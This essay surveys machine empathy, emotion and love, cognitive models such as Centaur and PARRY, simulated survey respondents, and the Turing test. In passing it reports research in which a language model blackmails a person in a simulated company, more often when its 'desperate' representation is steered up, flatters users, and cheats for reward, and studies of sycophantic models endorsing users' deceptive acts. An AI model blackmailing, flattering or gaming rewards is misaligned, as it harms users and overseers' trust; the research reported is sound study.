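Behaviour can establish that a machine notices what matters, provided the cases are varied enough. Suppose a machine could tell a colleague in the corridor who wants to pass unnoticed from one who hopes somebody will ask what is wrong. McDowell thought no rule book could teach this. The machine would have this ability whether or not it felt anything. A swindler who looks for lonely widows is also good at noticing suffering. Psychologists call this ability *cognitive empathy*. Lim and Yalçin contrast it with *affective empathy*, in which one person automatically mirrors another's emotion.

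Being moved could mean entering a state that changes what one attends to and wants to do, and evidence about a machine's internal organisation could establish that. It could also mean feeling pain at another person's pain. Neither behaviour nor organisation would establish this without a reliable theory of which systems have felt experience, and no such theory has general support.

Lim and Yalçin consider whether a robot that says it is sorry you had a bad day really feels sorry. They look for an answer in the body. A newborn baby cries when it is hungry or cold because its survival is at risk, and a low battery or an overheated motor threatens a robot in a roughly similar way. But a robotic vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger when its battery runs down, and hardly anyone thinks it feels hungry. Lim and Yalçin suggest sending all such signals through one central unit that classes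 them as good or bad. This unit would act like the insula, a brain region that monitors the body's state and is also involved in feeling pain and empathising with others. They doubt that a programmed table of bad states and responses would be enough to make a robot feel.

They also doubt whether anyone should try to build a robot that really feels sorry for people. Such a robot might have to be able to suffer, and its builders would then be responsible for its suffering. The robot would also have a motive to get rid of whatever caused its pain, possibly including the unhappy people who came to it for sympathy.

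It is hard to tell from a single act whether someone is helping for the sufferer's sake, because people also help to be thanked or to relieve their own discomfort. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues found a way to separate some of these motives. They had 44 female students watch another student, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Half the students could leave early if they refused, while the others would have to keep watching. The experimenters also led half of each group to think that Elaine was very similar to them, which tends to increase sympathy.

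| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18 per cent helped | 64 per cent helped |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91 per cent helped | 82 per cent helped |

Elaine was acting, and nobody received a shock. Most of the students who felt less for Elaine helped only if they would otherwise have had to watch, so they were probably trying to spare themselves the discomfort of watching. Nearly all the others helped even when they could easily have left. Each group had only eleven students, but the method is useful because it tests a motive by changing the circumstances so that different motives lead to different acts.

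As far as anyone knows, a language model has no discomfort to escape, but it may have learned to please. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Emotion* that models trained on people's ratings learn which comforting phrases the raters like, but get no feedback on whether the phrases helped anyone. This alone does not prove that such a model can't act for someone's sake. Children also learn to comfort others partly because adults praise them for it, and many grow up to do it when nobody is there to praise them.

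A better test is a case where pleasing someone and helping her require different replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who had discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering replies as better. These models behaved more like someone who wants to be liked than like a good friend. Developers have since tried to reduce flattery, and a model that reliably gave people helpful replies, even disappointing ones, would pass this test more convincingly.

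### Who writes the kinder reply?

People often judge AI replies to be more compassionate than human ones. *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate Than Expert Humans* (Ovsyannikova and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read descriptions of personal experiences and replies written by people or by a language model. In the first experiment, participants did not know who had written which reply. Overall, they rated the model's replies about 16 per cent more compassionate and preferred them 68 per cent of the time. The model's replies still did better when trained crisis responders wrote the human ones, and when the experimenters said which replies came from AI.

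Studies in medicine have had similar results. Howcroft and colleagues (2025) combined thirteen comparisons between chatbots and health professionals, and found that the chatbots were rated 0.87 standard deviations higher for empathy on average. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen professional's reply about 73 per cent of the time.

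These differences are large, but most of the judges were onlookers, not the people in distress. The replies were also written, which suits a language model. A nurse who says very little may comfort a patient by staying in the room. And someone who describes her troubles in writing has already supplied much of what the machine would otherwise have to detect.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by a language model. The experimenters told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had. Those who believed a person had written it found the reply more empathic and supportive, and it made them feel better. Participants' own suspicion that the supposed human had used AI also lowered their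 ratings.

The two sets of results are compatible. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different replies, and in their experiments the better wording outweighed any harm from the label. Rubin and colleagues gave people the same kind of reply under different labels, so only the label could make a difference. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found both effects in one experiment in 2024. The model's messages made people feel more "heard" than human messages did, but people felt less heard when they thought a message came from AI.

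James could have predicted the effect of the label. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, the label mattered mostly for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and much less for replies that only showed understanding. People who wanted emotional engagement also tended to choose a human. This seems to be more than prejudice against machines. If a reader values "my heart goes out to you" because someone feels for her, she has good reason to value it less when she doubts that anyone does. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, quoted by Li and colleagues, says emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship".

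But the label only changes what readers believe, so researchers have to study the model itself to find out whether the belief is true.

### Turning up the desperation

In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can look for a list of numbers, called a *vector*, that represents a pattern typically present inside the model when the text involves, say, desperation. They can also use a technique called *steering*, in which they add the vector to the model's internal numbers while it is running and see whether its behaviour changes.

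*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a test in which the model could blackmail someone in a simulated company. Without steering, it blackmailed the person 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers turned up the "desperate" vector and turned down the "calm" one, the figure rose to 72 per cent. Steering the other way reduced it to zero. The vectors also affected how much the model flattered people and whether it cheated to get a reward.

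Zare (2026) notes in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that similar emotions had similar vectors, and that the main differences between the vectors corresponded roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. The model also represented the emotion on its own side of a conversation separately from the other speaker's.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) examines how models express emotion in their writing. The researchers prepared descriptions of events without emotion words, so that the wording could not account for differences in the model's activity when it expressed different emotions. They identified components that produced the emotional expression and confirmed their role by disabling or strengthening them. Adjusting these components directly made the model express the intended emotion in 99.65 per cent of test cases.

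So emotion words in a model's output are not just a surface effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found that internal representations of emotion concepts lead a model to behave like a person under the influence of an emotion. They call these patterns of behaviour "functional emotions", but do not claim that the model feels anything. Steering shows that a representation affects behaviour, and a state could do that without feeling like anything.

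A model may also represent an emotion without having it. A novelist writing about a desperate man must have desperation in mind, and if we could strengthen that idea in her brain, her character would probably do more desperate things, but she need not be desperate herself. Zare makes the same objection more technically. Human writing already contains the relations between fear, anger and shame, so a model that learns to predict the writing may learn those relations and use them to choose words. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions also overlapped with vectors taken from stories about other people, as one would expect if the model treats its own part in a conversation much like a character's. Zare thinks evidence of the model's own emotions would have to depend on what had happened to the model itself, and not only on the human emotions in its training text.

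Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists who study emotion, object even to the word "functional". They say emotion has two main functions. The first is to interpret a situation, so that one person finds a rollercoaster frightening and another finds it exciting. The second is to reorganise how the person deals with the situation. In fear, for example, attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up, and the change lasts for a while. They accept that Claude does something like the first, though they point out that Claude seems to have a consistent pattern for each emotion and human brains do not. They do not think anyone has shown that Claude does the second.

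In their second point, they ask for the right kind of evidence, but they go too far when they say that the representations cause no shift in motivation or narrowing of attention. A rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent looks rather like a change in what the model is inclined to do. A language model performs the same sequence of operations for each word, but the weight it gives to earlier parts of the text depends on the text's content. Researchers could measure whether the "desperate" representation makes the model concentrate on a threat. Goldenberg and Gross would accept a positive answer, because they do not require a body or conscious feeling. They cite the fear in a crowd as an example of an emotion that no single body contains. Jefferson would not be satisfied, because he required the machine to feel the emotion.

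### The same man or one just like him

Love also has parts, though philosophers disagree about which are essential. Four are especially relevant to machines:

- The lover is partial to one person.
- The lover refuses substitutes.
- The two have a history together.
- The lover has something at stake in how the other person's life goes.

Partiality is visible in behaviour. A father who can save only one of two drowning children and saves his own shows it. But a paid bodyguard is also partial to one person, so partiality alone does not show love.

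To see what it means for love to refuse substitutes, suppose Anna's husband Tom dies on a business trip and an exact duplicate comes home. Like Swampman, the duplicate has no past, though he seems to remember the wedding. Anna notices nothing and treats him as lovingly as ever until she learns the truth. She may then become fond of the duplicate, or even stay with him, but she will probably grieve for Tom. If she had loved only Tom's jokes, looks and patience, she would have lost nothing, because the duplicate has them all.

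Before the discovery, Anna would behave the same way whether she loved Tom himself or only his qualities. The two cases differ in what she would do on finding out, which depends on how she represents him. Internal organisation therefore determines whether this part of love is present, and behaviour reveals it only in unusual circumstances.

In "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), the philosopher Niko Kolodny explained why Anna would be right to grieve. If our reasons for loving someone were their good qualities, we ought to accept a duplicate, and perhaps leave them for anyone with more of those qualities. Kolodny proposed that the reason is the relationship. A father's reason for loving his daughter is that she is his daughter, which no copy of her would be. On this account, loving someone means valuing your relationship with them for its own sake, and so valuing them too. This includes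 being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to them. The account fits families and long marriages better than love at first sight, where there is hardly any relationship to value yet.

If Kolodny is right, the third part of love depends on what has happened in the past. Present behaviour and feelings cannot establish a shared history, since the duplicate sincerely believes that he married Anna although he did not. The history must also affect the lover in the right way. Many chatbots can now store and retrieve notes on earlier conversations, but Zare argues that such a log is not yet a personal memory. It matters whether the past changes what the system values and expects or only gives it more text to read. For example, a model may write a warm letter of thanks but usually has no lasting sense of obligation to the person who helped it.

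Zare also thinks that a system can't have emotions of its own unless something is at stake for it. A system can ignore or contradict a sentence saying that its battery is low, but a flat battery stops a robot. This distinction is sensible, but it only partly explains what love requires. A robot that protects its battery has a stake in its own survival, as a wasp does, but a lover has a stake in somebody else and is worse off when that person's life goes badly.

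A system's internal organisation could show that its plans and priorities depended on another's welfare in this way. People disagree about whether love also requires felt experience. Anna still loves Tom during dreamless sleep, so love can't consist of continuous feeling. But if she could never feel joy at his return or grief at his death, it would be hard to say she loved him. Someone who agrees with James will say that the capacity for such feelings matters most, and no evidence yet shows that a machine has it.

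People can become attached to a particular machine and refuse a substitute. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained of losing a companion that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. The attachment was one-sided, because GPT-4o had been talking to millions of people and had no special reason to miss any of them.

### A chatbot with favourites

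Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*, proposes to give companion chatbots such favourites. He argues that a system which behaves identically towards everyone can't seem to care about anyone in particular. Remembering a user's tastes is not enough, because it takes nothing away from other users. His system guarantees every user ordinary service and then shares out a limited surplus, such as longer replies and opportunities for the chatbot to write first. The size of a user's share depends on this weight:

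weight = trust × (1 − e^(−turns / 12))

Here "turns" is the number of messages the user has sent, and "trust" is a number between 0 and 1 that can rise by at most 0.04 with each message. Suppose a regular user has sent 40 messages and has a trust of 0.8, while a newcomer has sent 4 and has a trust of 0.1. The regular user's weight is 0.77 and the newcomer's is 0.03. If a third user has a weight of 0.25 and there are eight opportunities to write first, the regular user gets six, the third user two and the newcomer none.

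Cochinescu admits that the name "trust" overstates what this number measures. It rises faster when the user writes longer messages or mentions something from earlier conversations. He points out that friends' messages often get shorter as they become closer, so the formula could count growing intimacy as a loss of interest.

He tested the system on invented users with a very small language model, measuring how differently it treated a known user and a stranger. The difference grew with the length of the relationship, as he had designed it to. When he replaced the user's history with somebody else's, about nine tenths of the difference remained in the largest test. Because the two histories were equally long, the system gave the same amount of extra attention with either one, and only a small part of its behaviour depended on whose history it was.

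The system favours people who have talked to it a lot, much as a café might give a free coffee to anyone with a full loyalty card. This is nearly the opposite of refusing substitutes. A version that relied more on the details of each history would come closer to refusing them, but it would still favour anyone with the right record. If Tom's duplicate logged in to Tom's account, the chatbot would greet him as an old friend. Anna would do the same at first, but she would care about the difference when she learned of it, whereas nothing in the chatbot's design would make it care.

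Cochinescu, who works on a commercial companion app, does not claim that his system loves anyone. He says that he has measured "the behavioral signature of caring, not caring". He recognises that the system could make lonely people dependent on it, so he would require companies to tell users that its favouritism is designed and to reduce it when a user shows signs of dependence. He would also forbid them to base the favouritism on payment or on keeping users talking.

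## What simulating thought explains about human thought

We can learn something from a machine about people who think and love, even if the machine does neither. Meteorologists learn a great deal about hurricanes from computer models that produce no real rain. In Hofstadter's dialogue, Sandy hopes to learn about people in the same way from a program that does sums like a schoolchild, including the careless mistakes. If someone managed to write it, Sandy says, "we'd know something about how clerks and schoolkids work", but Pat can't believe that anyone ever will.

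Even if someone did, what we learned would depend on how closely the program resembled the child. A pocket calculator gets the same answers as a careful child, but we learn nothing about children from it.

### Answers, mistakes and steps

Suppose two clerks multiply 17 by 24. The first multiplies 17 by 4 to get 68 and 17 by 20 to get 340, then adds them to get 408. The second adds 17 twenty-four times and also gets 408.

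The two clerks make different mistakes. If the first forgets to carry the 2 when she multiplies 7 by 4, she gets 48 instead of 68 and ends up with 388. If the second loses count, he will probably get 391 or 425, which are 23 and 25 times 17. Their speeds also differ. Multiplying 17 by 84 takes the first clerk hardly any longer, but takes the second about three and a half times as long.

A machine can therefore match a person in three ways, each more demanding than the last:

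- It gives the same answers.
- It also makes the same kinds of mistakes and is slow on the same problems.
- It also goes through the same steps. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this *strong equivalence*.

Mistakes often reveal the steps a person followed, which is why the order of children's errors mattered so much in the past-tense debate. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton wrote a program called BUGGY that did roughly what Sandy had in mind, for subtraction. A child who says that 52 − 38 is 26 and 61 − 28 is 47 is probably taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, not being careless. A program that does the same predicts that he will answer 34 to 70 − 44, and his teacher can check this by giving him the problem.

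A program that makes the same mistakes as a person and takes the same time may still not follow the same steps. It could add 17 repeatedly, wait until a person would have answered, and occasionally print the wrong answer, 388.

Deciding what counts as the same step also takes care. The first clerk remembers that 7 times 4 is 28, whereas a computer that multiplied in columns would work this out in binary. Pylyshyn thought the comparison should go down to the mind's basic operations and no further. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, quote his remark that a modeller who applied every possible restriction would reproduce a whole human being. They also quote Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1945 that the best model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". A model that matched its subject this completely would not explain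 anything about it.

People do not all use the same steps either. A third clerk might work out 20 times 24 and take away 3 times 24. A program that matched the first clerk's steps exactly would not describe how the other two reach the answer.

### Thinking aloud

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon hoped to write programs that solved problems by the same steps people use. They asked people to think aloud while solving problems, looked for rules of thumb in what people said, and wrote programs that used similar rules. Their General Problem Solver compared the current state of a problem with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it.

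Dreyfus prints a record of the program trying to turn one logical formula into another. The first formula contains the letter R and the second does not, so the program sets a goal of deleting R. It tries keeping only the left half of the formula, which loses Q, and then only the right half, which loses P. It then goes back and tries a different rule. Newell and Simon compared records like this with what a person said while working on the same problem. In 1961 they called the program "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking.

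Dreyfus objected that Newell and Simon had chosen tasks people can describe as they perform them, which excludes recognising a face or understanding a sentence. They had adjusted their program to match one person's performance, and even then they admitted five exceptions. Dreyfus compared this to Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. He knew that good theories can survive anomalies. For sixty years, Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, its closest point to the earth. But Newton's theory already worked elsewhere, and the best mathematicians in Europe kept trying to resolve the discrepancy. Dreyfus complained that Newell and Simon just moved on to new problems.

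He also accused them of arguing in a circle. When the program's record contained steps that the person had not mentioned, they assumed that the person had taken those steps unconsciously. They justified this by arguing that the simplest hypothesis is that people process information as digital computers do. They then cited the success of such programs as evidence for that hypothesis.

Chess shows what a simulation of thought might leave out. One player began his commentary by saying he had noticed an undefended rook, and only then worked through possible moves. He did not say how he had noticed it. MacHack, a 1960s chess program, once considered 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes before finding an excellent move, whereas a person considers perhaps 100 or 200. The program matched a good player's answer but used a very different method.

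The charge of circularity is serious, but Dreyfus was too hard on the five exceptions. Few theories in psychology have no exceptions, and Newell and Simon could count theirs only because their program gave definite predictions of what a person would do next. The player's silence about the rook doesn't settle much either. As Papert pointed out, people are unaware of much of what their minds do, so the player may have checked the pieces one by one without knowing it. Timing could provide independent evidence, because if he did check them this way, he should take longer to notice the rook when more pieces are on the board.

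Newell and his colleague George Ernst announced in 1967 that they were ending work on the program. It used so much of the computer's memory that it could solve only modest problems, and they expected conceptual difficulties to remain even on larger machines.

### A paranoid program

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid man who believed that gangsters were after him. It kept running totals for fear, anger and mistrust, which rose when the interviewer touched on certain subjects. The totals and the key words in each question determined which of its prepared sentences it printed. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teleprinter. Other psychiatrists then read the transcripts and identified the program about as often as they would have by guessing.

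PARRY was more than a trick, because it embodied a theory. Colby thought that paranoid people expect to be humiliated and protect themselves by blaming others. But the psychiatrists' mistakes did little to support this theory. Colby's team knew how patients talk and had written the sentences accordingly, so PARRY would have sounded a lot like a patient even if the theory was wrong. A paranoid patient is also unusually easy to imitate, since psychiatrists expect him to ignore questions and change the subject. (A typewriter that nobody had plugged in would do even better as a patient who refuses to speak.)

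### Ten million choices

Newell and Colby each started with a theory and wrote a program to fit it, but Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, started with data. They collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote them as text. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay out at different rates. They then trained Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices. They kept its original weights fixed, adjusted a small number of added ones, and called the resulting model Centaur. The final version appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

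To test Centaur, the researchers left a tenth of the participants out of the training data. Each model gave a probability p to the choice a person made, and its score for that choice was −ln p, so a lower score was better. According to the 2024 preprint, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one of the comparisons.

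Such scores are easier to understand when converted back into probabilities with the formula e^(−score). For people who were not in the training data, Centaur typically gave the correct choice a probability of 0.64, against 0.57 for the specialised models. The same calculation can be made for three tests on unfamiliar experiments:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
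| Familiar task, new story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Three slot machines | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logic questions | 0.19 | 0.15 | none |

In the test with a new story, people flew on magic carpets instead of in spaceships. Centaur's training data had included slot-machine experiments with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. These changes are fairly small. The logic questions are a harder test, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur did better than Llama here too. However, the questions came from a law-school admission test that normally offers five answers per question, and if these questions also had five, a model that gave every answer a probability of 0.2 would have done slightly better than Centaur.

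People tend to respond more slowly when several choices seem about equally likely. Binz and colleagues found that a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 40 per cent using Llama's uncertainty and 38 per cent using the specialised models'.

### Prediction without explanation

Scientists quoted in The New York Times (2025) disagreed about Centaur. Russ Poldrack of Stanford called it "pretty impressive", while Olivia Guest of Radboud University called prediction "a red herring", because nobody had used a theory of cognition to build the model.

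Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop Guest's complaint in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that the same training would have worked on almost any regular data, including data no human would produce. If people remembered long lists better than short ones, Centaur could have learned to predict that instead. Older theories such as ACT-R and Soar, which simulate memory and problem-solving with definite mechanisms, could not have fitted such a result. A model's success does little to explain why people behave as they do if it would have fitted the opposite result equally well.

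Binz and colleagues tried to show that Centaur is specifically human. It predicted people's strategies in some simple economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. This shows that Centaur had learned something particular to people, but it does not answer Orr and colleagues' objection, which is about what the same method could have learned from other data. Orr and colleagues also point out that the model has 7,000 weights for every choice in the data. That figure exaggerates the model's freedom to fit the data, because Binz and colleagues adjusted only the added weights, though these still come to about ten for every choice, which is plenty.

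Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur does not model how long any mental process takes. Its uncertainty helps to predict when a person will be slow, but it spends the same time on every response. Its memory is also unlike a person's. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, told *Science* in 2025 that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a test where people usually manage about seven.

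A more damaging result comes from letting Centaur make its own choices. When it predicts a person's next choice, it can see all their earlier ones, which makes prediction much easier. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with two slot machines. For 50 rounds the first machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, and then they swap. A person who notices the swap will change machines after a few rounds. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right about nearly every round, since most people seldom switch. But if the program plays the game itself, it will never switch from the first machine.

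Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama adapted more appropriately. (The comparison choices came from a standard model of learning, not from people.) Namazova and colleagues then used human data from an experiment in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Centaur did not reproduce this pattern, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored like people do on the same task.

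Researchers also gave Centaur a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. The player must discover an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

Other researchers have asked whether Centaur needs its special training or its instructions. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models written information about one of the experiments and had them predict 300 human decisions. Some predicted them about as accurately as Centaur did. In 2026 Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A. Someone who understood the instruction would have chosen A, but Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been right for the original task.

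### Simulated respondents

Companies and social scientists also use ordinary language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. The models tend to predict a group's average answer better than an individual member's.

In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions of the average effects across many people had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

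In the same year Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate individuals. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and asked it to answer a standard social survey as each person would. Its answers matched theirs about 69 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81 per cent of their own answers, so the model matched their answers 85 per cent as well as they did. Given only a person's age, sex, race and politics, it did 71 per cent as well.

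A larger comparison in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", models of individual members of an American survey panel, from each person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. The detailed personal information helped predict how people would differ from one another, but hardly helped predict their exact answers or the group's average.

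These results conflict less than they seem to. If 90 per cent of people own a telephone, a program that always answers "yes" will be right for 90 per cent of them, but it cannot identify the others. A high rate of correct answers can therefore go with a low correlation. The two groups also asked different questions. A two-hour interview may well reveal how somebody would answer a general social survey but not how she would react to an unfamiliar advertisement.

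*Augur* (2026) describes a system that simulates people's reactions to a change in a product or policy, then chooses one of five verdicts on how the change will turn out. The default version was right 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Versions running on the stronger models Opus and GPT reached 40 and 36 per cent, but several systems that skipped the simulation did better. Simulating the public seemed to make the verdicts too pessimistic. However, the systems without simulation ran on different models, so this comparison is not a fair test of simulation.

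The simulated people raised many of the right complaints. In sixteen cases where public reaction had decided the outcome, two language models used as judges found that the simulated concerns included 86 and 90 per cent of the real ones. Predicting what people might object to seems easier than predicting how strongly they will object.

### From a prediction to a theory

Defenders of Centaur can accept that it explains nothing by itself and still use it to find explanations. Binz and colleagues gave an example in *Nature*. In an older experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them, and some experts were more reliable than others. Binz's team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product that more experts like, and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

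This rule fitted the choices better than the theories in the original study, but much less well than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the new theory fitted as well as Centaur. It scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5, on a measure where lower is better, while the strict rule had scored 181.7. Unlike Centaur, the new theory can be stated in a sentence, and a psychologist can test it.

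Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, automated a similar search. People again chose between two products, but now each had up to five numerical ratings. The search began with two well-known theories. According to Take-The-Best, people follow the most reliable rating on which the products differ and ignore the rest. According to Tallying, they count which product wins on more ratings. In each of 25 rounds, a language model designed experiments for which the theories made different predictions, Centaur supplied the answers in place of people, and the language model rewrote whichever theory did worse.

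The researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. For each pair of products, they compared the share of people who chose the second product with the share a theory predicted. In the best of the new theories, people go through the ratings in order of reliability and stop if one difference stands out, but otherwise weigh all the ratings. Its predictions were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for Take-The-Best and 40 for Tallying. Theories from an earlier search that had used real people throughout were off by about 13 points, but they had an advantage because the researchers had found them using these same ten experiments.

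This is good evidence that an imperfect imitation can still be useful. Centaur only had to match people's choices where the rival theories made different predictions. The task also suited it because each choice was independent of the last, which avoided the problem Namazova and colleagues had found with long sequences. (Younes Strittmatter worked on both studies.) Jagadish and colleagues recommend going back to human participants when the remaining theories make nearly the same predictions, or when an experiment is too unlike those in Centaur's training data. They ran the search only once, on one kind of decision, so it is too early to say how often it would succeed.

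### Whether a human history would close the gaps

Centaur often matches people's answers in experiments like those it was trained on. It only partly matches their mistakes and timings, and it fails to reproduce some of the patterns that psychologists designed the experiments to reveal. Nobody has shown that it goes through the same steps as a person. Researchers can sometimes look for the steps inside a language model, as Anthropic did when it found two parallel paths for adding 36 and 59. To compare those steps with a person's, they would also need to know how people add in their heads.

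The lack of a human past does not explain these gaps very well, though a sceptic who thinks that thought depends on its origin might say it does. Llama has no human past either, yet it was better than Centaur at changing slot machines, so the difference must come from Centaur's extra training. Centaur can repeat 256 digits because the whole list is still in its input when it answers, and a human past would not change that. Swampman, who has no history at all, would have none of these gaps.

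A person's history does matter as a source of information. A digital twin is built only from what a woman has told the researchers, and much of what will decide her next answer was never recorded. More information about her past would probably make the twin more accurate. But a human stranger who had read the same answers would lack the same facts, even though he had a childhood of his own.

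## What passing the Turing test shows

The judge in a Turing test is also a stranger, and she has only a few minutes of typed replies, rather than a two-hour interview, to decide which of two witnesses is a person. If some of the limits that sceptics allege are real, her verdict may be weaker evidence than Turing hoped. How much weaker depends on whether those limits would show in conversation.

The questioner can discover some of a machine's limits by asking the right questions. A machine that could not cope with exceptions might tell her that Jack would take back a second dollar bill, and one that was never inventive would soon repeat itself. But a machine that felt nothing might give the same replies as one with feelings, and Tom's duplicate would describe the wedding as fondly as Tom. Passing the test can't rule out limits that don't affect the replies.

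A rule from probability theory makes the difference clearer:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with the ability ÷ chance of passing without it)

Suppose we put the odds that a machine has common sense at 1 to 1. If a machine with common sense would pass nine times in ten, and one without it only once in ten, a pass raises the odds to 9 to 1. But if an unfeeling machine would pass as often as a feeling one, a pass doesn't change the odds that the machine has feelings. Sandy and Chris disagree about how often an unfeeling machine would pass. Sandy thinks that feeling comes with thought, so an unfeeling machine would hardly ever pass a thorough test, while Chris thinks it might do so easily. A pass would not settle their disagreement, because they would interpret it differently.

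People have used the test in at least four ways:

- As a definition, on which thinking just is the ability to pass.
- As sufficient evidence of thought, on which anything that passes thinks, though other things may think too.
- As a probe of inner organisation, on which the replies reveal how the mind behind them works.
- As a measure of humanlikeness, on which the score shows how easily people take the machine for a person.

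### Dogs and toasters

The claim that the Turing test defines thinking is the easiest to reject. In the coffeehouse dialogue, Sandy calls the test the only way to test for thought. Chris asks how Sandy can also believe that cats and dogs have minds, since they would not pass. Sandy then claims only that anything that passes must think, and accepts that not everything that thinks can pass. Turing did not want to define thinking. As McDermott points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), Turing had designed a chess program, so he surely believed that a program could act intelligently without being able to talk.

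Pat doubts even Sandy's weaker claim. If a man wins Turing's original game, nobody concludes that he is a woman, so Pat asks why we should conclude that a winning machine thinks. Sandy answers that the man must at least have good insight into how women think, and that the machine would likewise have insight into being human. Pat's comparison is imperfect because giving convincing typed answers doesn't make a man a woman, whereas answering hard questions well is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by thinking.

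The philosopher Ned Block raised a more serious objection in 1981. He imagined a machine with a stored reply to everything a judge could type. If the judge begins with "It's so sunny today", the machine looks the sentence up in a table and prints the reply stored there, perhaps a remark that the forecast was for rain. The table also contains a reply to everything the judge could type next, and so on for an hour. Block concluded that this machine would pass but would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers who thought of them. He therefore held that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

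Nobody could build Block's machine. If messages can be up to 500 characters long and there are 100 characters to choose from, the judge has 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible first messages of full length, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Copeland and Proudfoot have argued that the machine therefore refutes the test only as a definition of thinking, which would have to hold in every imaginable world. Turing needed only the claim that anything that passes in the actual world thinks. This seems right if the test is meant as practical evidence. Language models are not machines of Block's type, because a few hundred billion weights could not store even a tiny part of the table.

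McDermott goes further and questions whether the machine would be mindless at all. If people had written all the replies in the table, he says, the intelligence might well be theirs. But suppose scientists had a computer model of a human mind, and an automatic procedure worked out the model's reply to every possible conversation and stored the results. Programmers often speed up software by computing results in advance, and McDermott regards the table as a version of the model optimised in this way. He argues that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too, although its life would last only an hour. In his view, people think the machine is stupid because they look at the simple program that searches the table and ignore the table itself.

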